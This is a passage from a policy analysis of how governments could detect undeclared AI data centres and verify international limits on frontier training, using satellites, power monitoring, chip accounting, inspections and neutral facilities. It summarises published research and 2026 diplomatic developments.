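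Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW limit comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A government with better images might detect smaller sites.

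A developer can also use a smaller site by training for longer, but waiting has a cost. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a simple rule for the longest run worth starting:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip performance per dollar + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of spending)

At current rates, the longest training run worth doing lasts about four and a half months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips, better methods and more money. If an international agreement slowed all three trends, the limit could rise to about two years, and the example run would then need only about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. An agreement could therefore make a violation easier to hide by making slow training worthwhile.

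More efficient chips have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the records for power and computing capacity at a single site have doubled every ten months and every seven months, respectively. These trends imply that computing per watt doubles about every two years, so a training run of a fixed size needs half as much power two years later. The largest runs stay conspicuous because they are growing about fivefold a year, but a treaty limit fixed at 10²⁷ operations would get harder to monitor every year.

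### Capacity is not use

Cooling equipment indicates how much heat a building can release, but not what work produces it. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction than activity in a finished building. Most operators can also switch the same chips between training and inference, or do both at once. It may even be unclear who is using a site, as Epoch AI found at the VNET campus.

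A power meter at the site could reveal more, because power use in ordinary large-scale training rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Inference has no such regular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested software designed to detect this pattern in readings from a meter outside the operator's control. With at least two readings a second, it detected training in 96% or more of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1%.

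An operator could try to disguise the pattern in its power use. The most effective method tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, disguised training also took roughly two to four times as much compute. However, the power data came from simulations, and other machines with a similar cycle would also set off the detector. A foreign government would need the host's permission to install the meter, or would have to install it secretly.

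Outsiders also can't see which buildings are working together. If a developer split the example run between ten linked sites of a little over 20 MW each, satellite images could reveal all ten sites, but not that they were training the same model.

### Counting the chips

Chip accounting compares the number of chips manufacturers have made and sold with the number inspectors or analysts have located. The difference sets an upper limit on how many could be in hidden data centres. The method is practical because few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use.

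In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had estimated global AI compute at 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI based this figure on financial reports and analysts' estimates because manufacturers often don't publish exact sales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a later total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies, while 1.12 million were in Chinese hands and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners.

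Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents in one place could still complete the example run in about two weeks. A government may also know who owns a chip without knowing which country the chip is in.

The Chinese total is especially uncertain. If the 1.12 million are H100-equivalents, they are about half of the 2.2 million that officials reported for June 2026. The two figures are for different dates, and the official total may include older chips that Epoch AI leaves out. Smuggling probably explains only a small part of the gap, since CNAS's central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

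Published figures for China also differ. In May 2026, Trivium China (2026) gave Inner Mongolia's AI capacity as 277,000 petaflops, or 17% of the national total, which implies about 1.6 million petaflops nationally. China Daily gave 297,000 for the same month and called it about a seventh of the total, which implies about 2.1 million. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) had identified more than 750,000 petaflops of projected computing capacity, well above official targets.

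Domestic production makes China's chips harder to count, because chips from Chinese factories don't appear in Nvidia's sales or TSMC's records. Outside analysts have to estimate output from the supply of manufacturing equipment and memory, but they can still set some limits. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

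China therefore probably can't build a secret stock of domestic chips on the American scale in the next couple of years. But an analyst whose estimate was only slightly off could still miss a frontier run. An error of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 5% of China's official total, and that many chips could complete the example run in under five months.

### Which programmes are easiest to watch?

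| Programme | What helps outsiders | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| China's hubs | The government names the regions; local officials publish some filings | Chip types, users, and sites outside the hubs |
| Gulf campuses | A few very large sites; American chip suppliers and operators | Tenants' workloads, and future sites if the UAE spreads them out |
| EU gigafactories | Public tenders, minimum capacities and public contracts | What commercial customers run |
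| Private US sites | Local permits, utility announcements and good satellite coverage | Rental agreements, and which sites work together |

The gigafactories should be the easiest to monitor but are also the least likely to be training the most powerful models. American sites are easy to find because local permitting is public, although building on federal land and generating power on site could reduce the number of useful documents. In the Gulf, the US government has a big advantage over other governments because it can question the American companies involved.

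China's hub policy helps foreign analysts by narrowing where they need to look, and journalists help by reporting on planned sites. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab that may partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg's sources revealed the plan well in advance, but the number and type of chips remained unknown. However, a new data centre in a crowded hub such as Ulanqab could attract less attention than the same building in an isolated area.

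### What are the chances of finding an undeclared project?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The example run would take about four years with 10,000 and less than five months with 100,000. Whether detection is good enough therefore depends a lot on how many H100-equivalents a state could actually hide.

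The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much of the world's AI compute China could divert before an agreement with the United States. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts a year in advance and that both sides are competent. The group is 80% confident that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips above, and the upper figure would be enough for the example run in under two months. The forecasters say their team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain, so these numbers are best taken as informed guesses.

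Parshall studies a different case, in which a private group in the United States hides chips behind the electricity meters of ordinary businesses. A cluster of 16 H100s with cooling uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. On its own meter, its high, constant demand would soon look suspicious. If it shared a meter with a business that uses at least five times as much power, inspectors would have to visit the site to find it. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide such a cluster.

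Spreading the chips out doesn't necessarily help the group, because inspectors need to find only one site. If a run needs *k* hidden sites among *N* possible ones, the number of random visits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is approximately:

visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

| Size of run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year | Visits a year in the worst case for inspectors |
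|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

These figures assume that inspections continue for two years and that inspectors always find any chips at the sites they visit. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, more technicians and more people who keep quiet.

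Some practical evidence suggests that utilities can find loads this small. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate, with each site using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters and investigated the differences. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

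Parshall's results depend on meter data that the inspectors can trust, so they apply best to a government searching its own territory. A government running a secret project could falsify the data, refuse visits or generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred MW. They consider spies, leaks and whistleblowers a highly feasible way to look for such a project.

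*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that international nuclear safeguards designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But in each case, other countries discovered the weapons programme or the government abandoned it before it had a bomb. Inspectors looking for secret AI training might have much less time, because a nuclear weapons programme usually takes years and a frontier training run can be over in three months.

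## Could inspectors verify an AI agreement inside these data centres?

Inspectors couldn't reliably verify a limit on frontier training today, even if governments gave them full access to the data centres. They could start counting chips and interviewing staff fairly quickly, but the equipment that would show what the chips had computed is still at the prototype stage. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that states could verify rules on data centre computing after five years of serious effort. Siting decisions affect how many places inspectors would have to visit and whose permission they would need.

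Suppose the United States, China and the other countries with large data centres agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without notifying the others first. That is a much milder rule than the one in an example agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence altogether, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four checks, which would apply to either agreement:

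- No large data centre or stock of chips is missing from a country's declaration.
- The declared data centres did no large jobs that their operators left out.
- The declared jobs took place as described.
- Those jobs complied with the rule.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice, so the weakest of these checks determines how reliable an agreement is. Satellites and chip accounting help find undeclared sites, but the other checks need people or equipment inside the building.

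### Catching a run from a few chips

Much of the recent work builds on Shavit's scheme for sampling chips, proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Built-in software would pause each chip at random, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model in its memory. The chip would keep a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The developer would store the full training record, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

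Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for them. A single chip from an undeclared run would be enough to expose it. For a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end, Shavit's formula comes to roughly:

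inspections a year = 2.4 × chips in the world ÷ chip-years of computing in the run

Shavit calculated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Larger runs are far easier to catch. The example run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 160,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 39,000 chip-years. If the world had 20 million H100s, inspectors would need to examine only about 1,200 a year.

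These numbers are encouraging, but they cover only chips that inspectors know about and that have the logging software. Many older chips lack the necessary hardware. The method also guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a copy of the model is evidence of a violation only if the chip made it after the run passed the limit.

### What inspectors could use

| Method | What exists | What is missing | How soon |
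|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Serial numbers, security cameras, experience from arms control | Reliable records of where existing chips went | Soon, because it needs little new technology |
| Network taps | Basic devices and small pilots | Tamper-resistant devices and software to interpret the data | Perhaps several months of focused work for devices outside the chip (Harack and colleagues) |
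| Signed records from chips | Security features on recent Nvidia chips | Protection against a state that attacks its own chips | Several years for new features to reach enough chips (Harack and colleagues) |
| Re-running parts of the training | Basic methods and small pilots | A secure facility that both sides trust, and tests for faked records | A few years, as part of a complete system (Harack and colleagues) |
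| Interviews and whistleblowers | Established practice | Protection for staff whose own government is cheating | At short notice (Baker and colleagues) |

Repairs make it harder for inspectors to count chips, because a technician who opens a machine could also swap a chip or disable a monitoring device. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had about four faults a day in the chips or their memory. At that rate, a site with 160,000 H100s would have about 40 a day, though many would need only a restart. An inspector could watch every repair, but Harack and colleagues think someone still has to work out how much that would slow the operator down.

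A network tap copies the data passing between machines. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system in which the inspecting government receives only signed hashes of that data, while the operator keeps the data itself on site. Inspectors later pick some records at random, and the operator has to load them into an isolated computer that outputs only the answer to a question both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the job was training. The operator can't substitute harmless records because their hashes wouldn't match the ones the government holds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a similar way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of machines, but doesn't try to solve the problem of undeclared data centres.

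Cankaya wants operators to be able to install such a system within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. These design goals may prove optimistic. For a gigawatt site at Epoch AI's average prices, 10% would be $2.6 billion and 1% would be $260 million.

A cruder option is to restrict the links between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' requests but the groups can't train a large model together. A single rack of 72 GB300s alone would take more than two centuries to complete the example run. Text needs so little bandwidth that a chatbot could work under a tight limit, but a service that analyses video might not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that such limits are specific to current training methods. DiLoCo, the method for training across distant sites, already needs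 far less bandwidth.

Chips could also sign their own records of which model and code they ran. This would give inspectors the most direct view of the computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has already used such security features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The participants in that pilot were cooperating, but under an international agreement the chips' owner might be a government with excellent hackers and unlimited time alone with the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

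Inspectors can check a training record by starting from a saved version of the model, repeating a short stretch of training with the declared data, and comparing the result with the next saved version. If a tenth of the record were false, 30 random stretches would have a 96% chance of including a false one. In a run of 10,000 stretches, repeating 30 would take 0.3% of the original computing. The results won't match exactly, because chips add numbers in varying orders and round them differently, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies. A developer might be able to construct a fake record that stays within that tolerance.

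Re-running also can't prove that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors could compare the site's power use with what the declared jobs should have needed, but at a very large site even a small percentage error could hide a lot of computing. Ten per cent of Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, enough to complete the example run in a little over three months. A government that concentrates its chips on a few campuses therefore gives inspectors far fewer sites to visit, but a cheater could hide more computing within each site's margin of error.

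Interviewing staff avoids these technical problems, and the large teams behind frontier models make it more likely that someone will report a violation. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would. With a team of 20, the chance falls to 18%, and a government would presumably choose those 20 for their loyalty. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on interviews alone. Baker and colleagues value them partly because staff could also expose attempts to defeat the monitoring equipment, but warn that automation may shrink the teams.

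### Early prototypes

The first pilots are tiny. The engineering firm Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with re-running for one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to the firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo has also tried to wipe a rack's memory in a way an inspector could confirm, so that no hidden model could remain. The first test reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough room for 60 copies of LongCat-2.0.

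Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid will install monitoring equipment, and the institute will direct independent experts who try to defeat it. Lucid won't see the experts' test plan in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. There are no results yet, and the project's 16 chips are one ten-thousandth of the number the example run needs.

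Lucid has a commercial interest in verification, but says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites an assessment by Amodo that the algorithms have advanced considerably, while physical security, safe installation of taps and secure computers for re-running are all behind schedule.

A lack of money may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for related work. That would buy a few hundred H100s at most. Harack and colleagues assumed five years of serious effort, and that effort has probably not begun.

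### Whose permission would inspectors need?

At Stargate UAE, the Emirati government would have to let inspectors into the country, and G42 would have to let them into the buildings. Oracle and OpenAI would have to provide the records, which the US government could forbid. If a developer split its training between ten countries, inspectors would have to negotiate access in each one, and they couldn't reconstruct the run if one host refused to cooperate.

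Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments and cloud companies to report violations, which they should notice before foreign inspectors do. Staying silent would then suggest they were complicit. But that inference could be unfair to a government like the UAE's, which may have little idea what its foreign tenants are computing.

State ownership would make it easier for inspectors to get into data centres in China. Beijing could order China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to admit them, and could use its national monitoring system to help prepare a declaration. But it could just as easily order the same companies to help it cheat. Cankaya's design assumes this worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. Private American operators would be harder to recruit into a secret project because they compete with one another, but they might go to court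 to keep foreign inspectors out.

The United States is also making some of its future sites harder to inspect. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive facilities, so that inspections don't threaten military secrets. But one of the Army's planned data centres is at Dugway Proving Ground, where it tests defences against chemical and biological weapons. It is hard to imagine Chinese inspectors getting regular access to Dugway, while the private campuses in Abilene and Memphis would be much easier to open to inspectors.

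For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in sealed shipping containers. Inspectors would check a container at a shared facility. Its owner could then move it to a secret location, where it would continue to send monitoring data. This would reduce the danger of giving an enemy a list of targets, but the idea is speculative. The owner would have to bring the container back for repairs, and the monitoring data might reveal where it was.

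### A data centre on neutral ground

Re-running a developer's training means putting its model and data on a computer that the inspecting side also trusts. Neither the US nor China would want to send its companies' secrets to the other's territory, so Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a third country, which both sides would inspect and guard together. Each side could have the right to erase everything if it suspected an attack.

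Choosing the chips would also be difficult, because China might suspect hidden functions in Nvidia's chips and the United States would certainly suspect them in Huawei's. Cankaya proposes running the same check on equipment from both sides and comparing the results. That makes it harder for either side to falsify a result, but the facility would still have to keep the data secret. Harack and colleagues know of no publicly available solution that would reliably do so against the most capable states.

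A more ambitious version would put a large share of each side's ordinary AI computing in neutral countries. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and a government that abandoned the agreement would lose access to those chips. This would make each side's promises more credible, but the host country could seize a very valuable site. A checking facility would give its host much less leverage, especially if several countries had one.

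The Gulf has the space and ambition for such a role, but it is not neutral. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, American companies are due to run Stargate UAE, and Iran has already attacked data centres in the country. Switzerland might be more acceptable to Beijing, but it would still need the American or Chinese government to supply the chips, and American export controls would apply to Nvidia's.

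### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. They compare a country's declarations with what they find, take samples and leave cameras behind. They also check the finished plant against its building plans for hidden rooms. The same check would make sense for data centres. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares such tools one by one with their possible AI equivalents.

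The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and it leaves punishment to governments. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies and governments in the same way.

AI training leaves much weaker physical evidence than uranium enrichment. Enrichment leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, sometimes long after the work has stopped. A finished training run leaves a model that fits on a disk and records that its owner can delete. An AI inspector may also have to examine the developer's most valuable secrets, whereas IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium without learning how to build a better reactor. This is why so much of the research is about checking data without seeing it.

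Technical progress also makes a fixed limit on AI harder to maintain. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium has been 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for decades, while the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues think verification can't keep a particular capability out of reach forever but could give governments time to prepare for it.

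The politics are different too. The main nuclear treaty requires inspections in countries that have promised not to build bombs, but not in the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China themselves, so the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which let each side inspect the other's missiles, are a closer model. But AI inspectors would have to establish what the chips had been used for, whereas the missile inspectors mostly had to count weapons.

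They would also have to deal with false alarms. A record might fail to match because of cheating, faulty computer memory or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya recalls the confident but wrong assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes and wants the parties to agree in advance on how they would investigate a mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing too many would help a cheater.

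### The diplomacy of 2026

The industry has started to ask for these tools. Amodo reports that on 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support technology that would help countries control the pace of automated AI development.

The United States and China are at an earlier stage. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government's account mentions compute or inspections.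 The incident channel could still help with verification, because governments would need a quick way to ask each other about suspicious readings.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, so the call doesn't commit the governments with authority over most of the world's AI compute.

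On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027.

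The independent checks in Burnham's proposal and the oversight in Guterres's come closest to inspection. But the published descriptions of these initiatives don't mention compute limits, chip counts or access to data centres, and "independent checks" could mean only testing finished models.

If countries agreed on a framework by Guterres's deadline of November 2027, they would probably have to do without most of the equipment Harack and colleagues describe. They could begin by declaring large sites, counting chips and protecting whistleblowers. A binding limit on training would be riskier, because a government that complied would have little assurance that its rivals were doing the same.
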